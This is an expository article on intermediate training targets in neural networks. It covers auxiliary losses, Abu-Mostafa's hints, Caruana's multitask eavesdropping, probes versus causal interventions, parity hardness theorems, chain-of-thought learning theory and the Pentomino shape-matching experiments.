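# Intermediate training targets and what neural networks learn internally

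## What is an intermediate target, and what could it change inside a network?

An intermediate target is a training signal for something between a neural network's input and its final answer. The target may be a concept that a hidden part of the network should represent, a partial result, or a reasoning step that the network writes out. Most training uses only an outcome target, which scores the final answer or behaviour and leaves open how the network arrives at it. Researchers add intermediate targets partly because some tasks are very hard to learn from the final answer alone, and partly because a network whose inner steps followed a known plan would be easier to check. However, a network that succeeds at the task may not be following the plan.

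### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these effects, working from the output back through the layers.

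Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, small patches in a picture) and keeps a vector of activations for each one. An operation called attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and a further component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, write the vector after layer ℓ as a running sum:

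h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information can persist through many layers even if nothing later uses it.

Language models usually go through reinforcement learning as well, which doesn't require anyone to supply the right output in advance. The model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

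### Where an intermediate target can attach

Researchers have built a test from Pentomino pieces, which are shapes made of five joined squares. Each picture contains three shapes, and the task is to decide whether all three are the same. An outcome target supplies only the yes-or-no answer for each picture, while an intermediate target also supplies the name of each shape. With eight equally common shapes to choose from, the three names carry nine bits of information and the yes-or-no label at most one. The names also split the work into recognising shapes and comparing them, whereas the final label doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a misread shape or a faulty comparison. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) recounts that networks trained in the standard way have been surprisingly poor at judging sameness, which seems trivial to people.

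The names can enter training at a hidden layer, which makes them a representation-level target. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, using transformers that judged whether two coloured shapes matched. They attached small classifiers to the activations at layer 3 and backpropagated the classifiers' errors into the network. One classifier predicted shape from half of the vector's dimensions, and another predicted colour from the remaining half. They also tried a target on the attention pattern, which rewarded attention within a single object in early layers and between objects in later layers.

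The older method is to add an extra output head, a small set of weights that uses a shared hidden layer to produce another answer, such as the three shape names. Users can ignore that answer once training is over. In a network with a single hidden layer, there is no real difference between an extra head and a target on the hidden layer.

For a language model, the steps can be text. The model learns to write "square, square, triangle" before it writes "no", either by imitating prepared traces or by receiving a reward for each correct step. Some researchers favour rewarding steps on safety grounds because people can inspect them. Both methods use process-level targets. Sometimes the same partial result can be a target either in the written steps or in a hidden layer. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) taught small transformers to multiply using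 written steps that were gradually deleted, and separately using a hidden-layer target for a running sum.

Ordering the training examples is the loosest form of guidance. A curriculum might start with pictures of large, plain shapes and introduce small, rotated ones later. It doesn't label any intermediate steps, and it affects the hidden layers only through what they have learned by the time the hard examples arrive.

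### The objective with an auxiliary loss

When the target sits on a hidden layer or an extra head, training usually minimises a sum:

L = L_task + λ·L_aux

L_task is the error on the final answer, L_aux is the error on the intermediate concept (the auxiliary loss), and λ is a number the designer picks. At λ = 0, only the final-answer error affects training. At a very large λ, the network gets the shape names right, but the gradient from the final answer has little effect. If some setting of the weights makes both errors zero, that setting is a minimum whatever the value of λ. λ still affects the path that training takes, and it determines the trade-off between the two errors when training cannot reach such a setting.

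No general rule gives the right weight, since the two errors may be on different scales and change at different speeds. Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu (2025), in *Generative Hints*, penalised image classifiers for changing their prediction when a picture was flipped, shifted or recoloured. They tried weights from 1 to 100 and settled on 1 for one architecture and 50 for another. Their auxiliary loss dropped from roughly 0.2–0.8 to below 0.001, while average accuracy on four image collections rose by 0.07 to 1.32 percentage points. Their target concerned the output, not a hidden concept, but in both cases a network can reduce an auxiliary loss almost to zero and gain little on the main task.

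If the auxiliary head sits on layer ℓ, its error depends only on the head's own weights and the weights up to that layer, so its gradient with respect to the weights above is exactly zero. The auxiliary loss therefore trains the lower layers to make the concept available, but it does not train the upper layers to use it. The upper layers learn from L_task alone. If another feature lowers L_task just as well, the objective does not prevent them from using that feature instead.

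### Hints and eavesdropping

The practice goes back to about 1990. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* credits Suddarth and Kergosien with proposing to add an auxiliary task that helps train a network. Around the same time, Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, was developing a general theory of what he called hints.

In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa defines a hint as any known property of the function f that the network should learn. Formally, a hint is a set of functions that includes f. His method turns every hint into examples. If f is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), then any x is an example of the hint, and the error of the network's current function g on it is (g(x) + g(−x))². Computing this error does not require knowing f(x), so the examples can be invented. In *Scientific American*, Abu-Mostafa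 (1995) described two imaginary credit applicants who differ only in salary. A system that approves the lower-paid applicant must also approve the higher-paid one.

The ordinary training examples then become one more hint, and training minimises the weighted sum α₀E₀ + α₁E₁ + … + α_M E_M, where each E is the error on one hint. The objective with a single λ is the case with one extra term. Abu-Mostafa wrote that the choice of weights is usually crucial to the quality of the solution. He also pointed out that a designer can implement a weight through the training schedule, by showing more examples of a hint instead of scaling up its error.

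He also required, at minimum, that a function matching f perfectly have zero error on every hint. Any true statement about f meets this requirement, but a target on a hidden layer may not. A network could answer correctly on every picture of three shapes while its third layer held nothing resembling shape names, and the auxiliary loss would still penalise it. An intermediate target can therefore push training away from correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the designer chose the concept.

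The hints closest to intermediate targets are those Abu-Mostafa called catalytic, where the network must also learn to output a feature that is useful for the main task. In *Hints and the VC Dimension*, Abu-Mostafa (1993) analysed catalytic hints and invariances, examining how a hint changes the VC dimension and how many examples are needed to learn the hint itself. The VC dimension measures how rich a class of functions is, and so how many examples learning needs.

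Rich Caruana, then at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the same device from multitask learning, which trains one network on several related tasks at once. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* traces the benefits of multitask learning to the way gradients from all the tasks add up at a shared hidden layer. One mechanism Caruana derived from this is "eavesdropping". Suppose a feature F is useful for two tasks, but is easy to learn from one and hard to learn from the other because the other uses F in a more complicated way. A network trained only on the hard task may never develop F. If it also trains on the easy task, it develops F for that task, and gradient descent can then connect the hard task's output to F. The catalytic hint is the simplest case, where the easy task is F itself. In the three-shapes picture, naming the shapes is the easy task and judging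 sameness is the hard one.

Another of Caruana's examples shows how an outcome label can hide a feature. The main task is "A or F". When A is true, the answer is yes whatever F is, so the labels for those training cases contain no information about F. If the network is also trained on "not-A or F", every case has a label that depends on F. In experiments, Caruana found that backpropagation learned a hard feature shared by both tasks, such as parity (whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even), better when the network was trained on both.

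In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) took a network that predicted steering direction from a strip of 32 pixels in a simulated driving task and added eight outputs, including the positions of the road's edges and centre. Steering error fell by about 16% compared with the best single-task network and 28% compared with the average one. When he shuffled the extra labels among the training cases to test whether their content mattered, the gain disappeared. This rules out the possibility that extra outputs help merely by adding noise or changing the effective learning rate. Abu-Mostafa had run a similar check on a currency trading system, where an uninformative hint had no effect and a false one quickly made performance worse.

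Training on a related task makes eavesdropping possible but doesn't guarantee it. Caruana noted that a task can ignore hidden units by keeping its connections to them small. In one contrived experiment, two tasks could have used the same representation, but he made one of them strongly prefer a different one. The other task, which had no preference when trained alone, then usually settled on a third representation that the two did not share. Adding a related task had steered the main one away from the representation that would have served both. This didn't trouble Caruana much, because his aim was accuracy and he explicitly set aside whether what the network learned was intelligible.

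### Learnable, readable, used

An intermediate target might have three effects, which anyone who wants more than accuracy has to distinguish. First, it may make the task learnable, so that the network scores well on new examples with the target but not without it. Second, it may make the concept readable, so that an observer can recover it from the activations. Third, it may lead the network to use the concept, so that the network's answer depends on the concept's internal value in the way the designer intended.

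Test scores can only show a change in learnability. In the experiments by Lepori and colleagues, networks trained from scratch on the two-object task, with few combinations of shape and colour, reached 76.5% on the test set. The shape-and-colour target raised this to 94.6% and the attention target to 93.9%. On a harder task, which asks whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, the networks stayed at chance without an intermediate target. The shape-and-colour target alone brought them to 54.4%, the attention target alone left them at chance, and the combination reached 94.1%. These large effects make it plausible that the networks came to work in the intended stages, but networks that solve the task in other ways could get the same scores.

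To test whether a concept is readable, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from the activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(W·h + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are the probe's weights, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract. A more flexible probe may compute the concept itself from other information in the activations, so its accuracy leaves unclear whether the network had already computed the concept. Barez and colleagues therefore advise keeping probes simple and comparing them with a control, the same kind of probe trained on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies is called the probe's selectivity.

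A network may not use a property even if a probe can read it from a hidden layer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes extracted a property with high accuracy although the task did not need it. Probe accuracy is even weaker evidence of use when the concept was supervised during training. An auxiliary head on a hidden layer is often itself a linear probe, and the network's weights have been trained to make it accurate. A later probe that finds the concept in that layer therefore mostly confirms that the auxiliary loss, L_aux, went down.

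Testing for use requires a causal intervention, meaning that the researcher changes an activation and watches the output. One method removes the concept. If a probe has found a direction w that encodes it, the researcher replaces h by

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h lying along w and leaves the rest alone. With h = (3, 2) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). If performance collapses, the network probably needed what was there. Activation patching substitutes a value instead: the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer moves towards that of the first input.

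Probes and interventions can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image transformer that counted simple shapes perfectly. They took a picture of two objects and a copy with one object erased, then patched the remaining object's activations from the first picture into the second. Although that object looks identical in both pictures, patching its activations in the middle layers changed the answer from one to two. Linear probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens in those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. The study covers one trained model and 20 pairs of pictures. With more objects, the patches sometimes moved the answer only part of the way, so the middle layers seem to carry some information used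 to produce the count rather than the count itself.

Lepori and colleagues saw a related pattern in a pretrained network that had learned the two-pairs task without intermediate targets. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could tell whether a pair of objects matched. Adding the probe's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair reliably changed the network's answer at layer 5, but soon stopped working in deeper layers, even though the probe was just as accurate there. Most likely, the later layers had already used the judgement, and the probe was reading a leftover copy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found something similar in language models. Deleting the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the output far more often than deleting an equal number that only the probe relied on.

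Interventions also have limitations. Deleting a direction may damage other concepts that overlap with it, or fail to remove all of the intended one. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may still use a concept even if the intervention leaves the answer unchanged, because a redundant copy elsewhere may have taken over. Patching depends on choosing the right layer and token.

For the three shapes, a fair test would start with a picture of two squares and a triangle, replace the triangle's shape code at the supervised layer with a square's, and check whether the network's answer changes from no to yes. If the auxiliary head now outputs three squares but the answer is still no, the network is getting its information about the shapes by another path.

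## Why do some tasks become learnable only when their steps are labelled?

A network can have enough weights to perform a task and still fail to learn it. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs small early changes to lower the loss. On some tasks, such changes barely lower the loss when the network is trained only on final answers. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of k bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The subset is the same for every input, and the network must learn it from labelled examples.

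If n = 5 and the hidden subset consists of bits 1, 2 and 4, the input 01010 has two ones among those bits, so its label is 0. The function is b₁⊕b₂⊕b₄, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

### Representing parity and finding it

Small networks can represent any parity function on n bits. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that a single hidden layer of about 1.5n units is enough. The networks trained in the paper had 10n units, but their accuracy after a fixed number of training iterations fell as n grew. At around n = 30, they did no better than guessing.

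A shortage of data can't explain this. Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidate subsets, so a little over 30 examples will usually single out one of the 2³⁰ possible subsets. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds that subset quickly if each example is treated as an equation modulo 2.

A parity task with three bits, all of them relevant, shows why gradient descent struggles. The inputs with an odd number of ones are 001, 010, 100 and 111, and those with an even number are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each bit is 1 in exactly two inputs of each group, so no single bit helps predict the label. Knowing two bits doesn't help either, because the third can still make the total odd or even. A network that has picked out two of the three bits therefore predicts no better than one that has picked out none, and training has no partial success to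 build on.

The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, however much the subsets overlap. If the labels are +1 and −1, the average product of two such parities is zero, which makes them orthogonal.

### How much of the gradient depends on the hidden subset

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this observation into a bound. Let H be the set of candidate target functions, and let F_h(w) be the average loss over all inputs when h is the true target and the network has weights w. They asked how much the gradient would differ if another function from H were the target:

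Var(H, F, w) = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)‖²

When this variance is close to zero, gradient descent takes practically the same step whatever the target is. The theorem requires that the candidates be orthogonal to each other, with an average square of at most 1. The loss must be either the squared error or, for targets of ±1, a function r of the output times the label, where r changes no faster than its argument. Let G(w)² be an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Then

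Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|

where |H| is the number of candidates. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, so the bound is G(w)²/2ⁿ. For n = 30, the gradient for a particular subset typically differs from the average gradient by at most G(w)/32,768.

The reason is easiest to see for squared error, where the gradient depends on the target only through the correlation between the target and the derivative of the network's output. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually orthogonal functions, since the squares of all those correlations add up to at most its own squared size. Here that total is at most G(w)², so the average over the 2ⁿ candidates is at most G(w)²/2ⁿ. The architecture affects this bound only through G(w), so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the problem.

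The bound also suggests why small subsets are easier. If exactly three of 30 bits matter, there are 4,060 candidate subsets, compared with about 155 million if 15 matter.

The theorem concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, but networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon objected in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the bound doesn't prove SGD cannot learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on individual inputs. In the 2018 paper, they expected that carefully prepared starting weights would make a random parity learnable. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) credits Abbe and others with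 later showing this for SGD. The failure of networks with ordinary random starting weights is well documented in experiments, but proving it requires further assumptions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested how an intermediate target affects the gradient. Every input was a set of k pictures, each 28×28 pixels and showing a single line that sloped up or down. The final label was the parity of the slopes. One network gave each picture a score, and a second network combined the scores. The first network had to learn to read slopes from a label that mixed k of them together, although there was no hidden subset to find. With only the final label, training worked for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 iterations. With an extra loss on the slope of each picture, training reached good solutions within 2,500 iterations.

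They then estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient that reached the first network at the start of training. Without slope labels, the ratio became extremely small once there were three or more pictures. This fits the theory but doesn't guarantee that training with the labels will succeed.

### What changes when every step has a label

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to compute parity by writing out each step. For b₁⊕b₂⊕b₄, the network writes b₁, then b₁⊕b₂, then the answer, so for the input 01010 it must write 0, 1, 0. Each value after the first combines the previous value with one new bit.

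The network can learn that the last step needs bit 4 because the trace supplies the previous value as an input. When the previous value is 0, the answer always equals b₄, and when it is 1, the answer is always the opposite of b₄. All the other input bits still match the answer only half the time. A simple network can treat the two cases separately and find a perfect correlation with b₄ in each, whereas pooling them would cancel the correlations out.

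The labels also split the search into smaller ones. With 20 hidden bits out of 40, there are about 138 billion possible subsets, but a trace replaces the single choice among them with 20 separate choices, each among 40 bits.

Wen and colleagues proved three theorems for a simplified transformer. The theorems apply when n is large and n/k is between log⁴(n/δ) and log⁵(n/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

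The first theorem is that a one-layer network can represent the parity without a trace. The second is that learning it from answers alone, to any accuracy reliably above chance, takes a number of examples exponential in k. This holds for a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of passes over the data, when training uses less than about nk bits of memory, which is too little to retain the examples needed to work out which bits the parity depends on. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it stores about n examples of n bits each. The third theorem is that a one-layer network of the same kind learns the task perfectly from traces with a number of examples almost linear in n.

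The proof of the third theorem follows training through three phases:

1. Attention starts out uniform, so every position receives an equal mix of all the earlier tokens. The MLP picks up the correlation between the next value and the new secret bit, and its weights begin to line up with that bit's vector.
2. Because the MLP now responds to the secret bit, more attention to that bit lowers the loss. The gradient on the attention weights strengthens this link much more than the others, until nearly all the attention goes to one token.
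3. The MLP now receives just the previous value and the right new bit, and it learns to combine them.

After training, attention is nearly "one-hot" at each step, with the weight on the correct bit within 1/n⁸ of 1 and every other weight within 1/n⁸ of 0. In a one-layer network, the MLP receives only the current token and what attention brings to it, so the network must be using the previous value and the intended bit to compute its answer. The theorem therefore shows that the network uses these values, as well as that it can learn the task. But the running parity is stored in the written trace, so the network doesn't have to carry it from one step to the next in its activations.

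Wen and colleagues trained standard transformers in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, drawing fresh examples throughout. With n = 30 and k, the number of secret bits, ranging from one to four, they varied the number of layers and attention heads from one to four. The number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with k in every configuration without traces, and was far smaller with them. At n = 100, a network with one layer and one head needed more than the limit of ten million examples without traces once k reached 4. With traces, it learned every parity they tried, from 20 secret bits up to all 100, and the number of examples grew roughly linearly with k. In a trained network with 20 secret bits out of 40, each step attended mainly to the expected bit.

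Repeating the data can also help. For n = 20 and k = 6, Wen and colleagues trained networks without traces on just 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs, for up to 1,000 passes. Almost all of the architectures reached perfect accuracy on new inputs. A network trained with traces needed five passes. A four-layer network learned the task from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. In the successful run, the loss stayed flat for a long time while attention gradually concentrated on fewer tokens, and accuracy jumped once all the heads were sparse. Step labels are therefore one way to reach sparse attention quickly, but networks can also develop it without them. Curricula and rewards are other possible substitutes for the labels.

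The evidence that the same thing happens outside parity is weaker. Wen and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B, a general language model, school mathematics problems with and without worked solutions, and found sparser attention when the solutions were present. But their measure takes the token with the most concentrated attention in each text, and a text with a worked solution has more tokens to choose from. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was trained further on mathematical text that included worked steps, had sparser attention than Qwen2-7B on the same problems. That comparison avoids the difference in length, but the two models' training differed in much more than the presence of steps.

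### From parity to every efficient computation

Wies and colleagues had earlier proved, using a different trace, that step labels can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. They arranged the hidden bits in a binary tree. The first labels give the parity of each pair, the next ones combine those parities two at a time, and so on up to the answer. With 16 hidden bits out of 32, this makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 labels.

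Each label depends on two earlier values, and only through their sum s. The expression 2s² − 4s + 1 gives +1 when s is 0 or 2 and −1 when s is 1, so every step is a simple quadratic function. The theorem covers a wide recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a hidden state. The number of SGD updates it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the number of earlier values that a single step depends on. With labels, that number is only two. Without them, the answer depends on half of all the input bits at once, so the number of updates grows exponentially with the input length and the guarantee is no longer useful.

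A trained network must also cope with its own mistakes. During training, it always receives the correct earlier labels, a practice known as teacher forcing, but at test time it continues from its own outputs. Wies and colleagues used a union bound to bound the resulting error rate. If the network would get every step right when given the correct earlier steps, its own trace matches the correct one and its answer is right. The answer can therefore be wrong only if the network would get at least one step wrong under teacher forcing, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates under teacher forcing.

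For the tree with 15 labels, an error rate of 0.1% at each step means that at most 1.5% of answers are wrong. An input of 256 bits, 128 of them hidden, needs 127 labels, so the same error rate per step allows up to 12.7% wrong answers. To guarantee at most 1% on this longer task, the average error per step must be below 0.008%. The requirement gets stricter only in proportion to the length of the trace. The bound holds whether or not errors at different steps are independent.

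Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. On 32-bit inputs, it learned the task easily with the tree labels but learned nothing from answers alone in over two million training steps.

The result extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Any such function has a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size is polynomial in the input length, and splitting the large gates leaves each with only a few inputs. If the labels give the output of every gate, with each gate listed after those that feed it, the trace again consists of simple steps. The theorem then guarantees that the recurrent network can learn the function with polynomially many examples and updates.

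Wies and colleagues based the negative half of this more general result on cryptography. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. Predicting their outputs noticeably better than chance in polynomial time would break the encryption. So no efficient algorithm can learn these functions without step labels, whereas parity is hard specifically for methods like gradient descent. Step labels remove the obstacle because they reveal the intermediate steps of the computation, which a user of encryption keeps secret.

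### The hardest step and the number of steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their algorithm learns a separate function for each step and then chains the functions together. All the steps share the same worked examples, so the whole task needs only as many examples as its hardest step. They also constructed the weights of a transformer that carries out this algorithm, with depth proportional to the number of steps.

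For parity they used only two steps. The first copies the bits that matter and replaces all others with 1, and the second takes the parity of the result (they write bits as +1 and −1, so a 1 has no effect). They proved that without the first step, their algorithm can't learn all parities once n is large enough, however many examples it has. Without that step, the algorithm fits a linear function of a fixed set of features, and no such function can approximate every parity. The learner fails because it can't represent the answer, which is a different reason from the one in Wen and colleagues' theorem.

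Error bounds also grow with the number of steps. Yang and colleagues' bound multiplies the errors of the individual steps by a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even if no step's function magnifies an error in its input, the constant is 2ᵏ for k steps, or 1,024 for ten. The union bound of Wies and colleagues grows much more slowly because their steps are single bits, each either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues allow steps with continuous values, so a small error in one step can grow in the next.

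They tested both effects on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications on two integers. The prompt contained ten worked examples, and the model had to apply the same unknown chain to new numbers. When the examples showed every intermediate result, it succeeded on 97% of chains with one operation and 56% of those with eight. When the chain had two operations and the examples hid the result between them, it succeeded on 35%. Eight visible steps were therefore easier than one step that combined two operations, although adding steps clearly lowered accuracy too.

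On ten-bit parity with 100 examples, the masking step raised GPT-4o's success rate from 54% to 94% when the answer depended on four of the bits, but only from 52% to 58% when it depended on eight. The masked string shows which bits count, but the model must still compute their parity in a single step. With eight bits, that step probably became the hardest.

### Do the labels add information or save computation?

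A trace could help by giving the learner more information about the target or by making the target easier to find. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their model, a single unknown function f takes a string and produces the next token. Applying f T times, and adding each new token to the string, generates the trace, whose last token is the answer.

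For an unrestricted learner, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class that f comes from. With answers alone, this number can grow in proportion to the VC dimension times T. Joshi and colleagues showed that with traces it grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension times log T. Traces help because every step applies the same function f, so each trace contains T labelled examples of f.

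Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, improved on both halves. They proved that with traces, the number of examples needn't depend on T. With answers alone, it can grow with T at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on the class of functions, so traces save many examples for some classes and hardly any for others. In these results, only the final answer has to be correct at test time. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework with a stricter standard, in which one wrong token anywhere in the trace counts as a failure.

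Traces can reduce computation even more. Suppose f takes a weighted sum of the last few bits and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. With traces, Joshi and colleagues can find suitable weights by linear programming, which runs in polynomial time. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the task from answers alone, assuming that circuits built from a few layers of such thresholds are hard to learn. That assumption holds if, for example, RSA encryption is hard to invert. They don't know whether traces reduce the number of examples needed in this case.

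Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured how much a trace tells the learner (CoT stands for chain of thought). Take the true function h* and any alternative h that gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Their measure is

I(ε) = min over such h of −log P[h and h* give the same trace and the same answer]

For a finite class H, a learner that picks any function consistent with the training data needs about (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε) examples, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With answers alone, ε replaces I(ε). Suppose the closest wrong alternative gives a different answer on 1% of inputs, but a different trace or answer on half of them. Then ε is 0.01 and I(ε) is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, so the learner needs about 69 times as many examples without traces as with them. Altabaa and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for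 how the number of examples depends on ε.

The gain varies widely between tasks. The simulations included finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read a string and then accept or reject it. When the strings had ten symbols and the trace showed the visited states, the measure predicted a 600-fold reduction in the number of examples needed, and the simulations showed reductions of between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For repeated threshold functions, the predicted reduction was sixfold and the measured one about fivefold. The learner in these simulations was an exhaustive search over all candidates, not a neural network.

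By this measure, step labels add nothing for parity. The hidden subset {1, 2, 4} and the wrong candidate {1, 2, 5} give the same answer whenever b₄ = b₅, which happens half the time, and their traces agree in exactly the same cases. So I(ε) is 0.69 with or without the trace. For three hidden bits out of 30, the formula gives 19 examples at 99% confidence either way. The labels therefore don't guarantee that an exhaustive search will need fewer examples, and the large benefit that Wen and colleagues observed must come from making the subset easier for gradient descent to find.

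### Where the proofs stop applying

All the positive results assume that someone can label the steps correctly. For parity, the person writing the traces must already know the hidden subset. In Yang and colleagues' version, the masked string nearly reveals this subset, because a bit that belongs to it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking masked in all ten examples. The labels therefore give the learner a known solution in a form it can learn from. Other tasks are less circular, because people can label the steps without knowing how to program them. For example, they can name the shapes in a picture without being able to write a program that recognises them.

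The steps must also be the right ones. If a trace for 20 hidden bits reveals only the first, the network still has to learn a parity of 19 bits. Wies and colleagues used a number of labels that grows with the length of the input, and they left open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

Even correct labels can do harm if the learner cannot reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class of functions in which one function gives perfect answers but no function ever matches the traces in the data. If a learner minimises errors on the trace and answer together, every function in the class has the same high error, including the one with perfect answers. The learner would learn the task normally if it ignored the traces. When some function in the class fits both the traces and the answers, traces can't reduce the information available to the learner, but a designer rarely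 knows whether a network can represent such a function.

Finally, the learners in the proofs differ from the networks used in practice. Wies and colleagues train only the recurrent weights of a very wide network and leave the rest at their random starting values. Wen and colleagues fix the token vectors and choose a convenient starting point, and their theorem covers only parity with one new bit per step. Yang and colleagues show that suitable transformer weights exist, but not that training would produce them. The results of Joshi, Hanneke, Altabaa and their colleagues don't involve neural network training.

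The experiments with standard transformers suggest that the main effect does not depend on these simplifications, at least for parity. But the two proofs about trained networks rely on steps that the network writes out and then reads back as input. Neither proof covers a target on a hidden layer, where later layers have to pick up the concept from the activations.

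## What happens in experiments when the step labels are added or removed?

The evidence on hidden-layer labels comes from experiments that train a network with and without them, and the best known uses the three-shapes task. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) built the task in *Knowledge Matters* to test whether some problems are too hard for a learner working alone but become easy once someone else supplies the intermediate concepts. The labels made a large difference to their network, but other networks have since learned the task without them.

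### The Pentomino experiment

Each picture has 64×64 black or white pixels, divided into an 8×8 grid of blocks. Three blocks each contain one of ten kinds of shape, and the rest are empty. The program that makes the pictures rotates each shape by a multiple of 90 degrees, draws it at one of two sizes and centres it in its block, so shapes never overlap.

The network has two parts, a block network and an answer network. The block network processes one block at a time, with the same weights for all 64, and outputs 11 numbers for each. The answer network takes all 704 numbers and predicts whether the three shapes match. In the runs with hints, ten of the 11 numbers stand for the kinds of shape and the last for an empty block. Gülçehre and Bengio trained the block network on the correct category of every block, then trained the answer network on its outputs. In the runs without hints, they trained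 both parts together on the final label alone, after trying 120 combinations of layer size and learning rate.

The table gives the error on new pictures for different numbers of training pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network, with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Two-part network, no hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Larger two-part network, no hints | – | – | 6.7% |
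| Fully connected network with Lp units (a more flexible activation function) | 50.5% | 45.0% | 31.9% |
| Convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Support vector machine | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

Nearest neighbours, decision trees and an ordinary fully connected network also stayed near 50%.

The two-part network trained without hints made no errors on its training pictures at any of the three sizes, but the solution gradient descent found didn't carry over to new pictures. This differs from the failure in the parity theorems, where the gradient contains almost no information about the target. The convolutional network's failure was somewhat like the parity case, with about 50% error even on the training pictures. Gülçehre and Bengio concluded that the hints helped both to fit the data and to generalise from it.

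The labels also made the block network's task very easy. Ten kinds of shape, four rotations and two sizes give at most 80 patterns. The 40,000 training pictures contain 120,000 shapes, so each pattern appeared with its label about 1,500 times. The block network learned the patterns perfectly in one pass through the data. The 30.7% error that remained with 20,000 pictures therefore probably came from the answer network, which had to learn from final labels alone how to compare shapes that could be in any of 64 places.

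### Taking the pictures away

Gülçehre and Bengio also ran control experiments that replaced the picture in each block with a code, so the network no longer had to recognise anything. When the code had ten bits, one for each kind of shape, a network with one hidden layer learned the task perfectly within a few passes. Adding separate bits for rotation and size made the task harder, but two kinds of neural network still reached zero error, while a support vector machine got 35.6% of new cases wrong.

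The next code had 80 bits, one for every combination of shape, rotation and size. It carried the same information, but the network now had to learn which eight bits belonged to each shape. A network with tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, fitted the training data perfectly but got 22.5% of new cases wrong. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, performed at chance for about 120 iterations and then solved the task.

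In a further experiment, two codes counted as the same only if they were identical, so the network didn't have to group the 80 codes into ten shapes. The tanh network's error was 25.8%, slightly higher than before. The number of distinct codes therefore seems to have mattered more than the grouping. If so, shape names help partly because they reduce 80 patterns to ten before the comparison begins.

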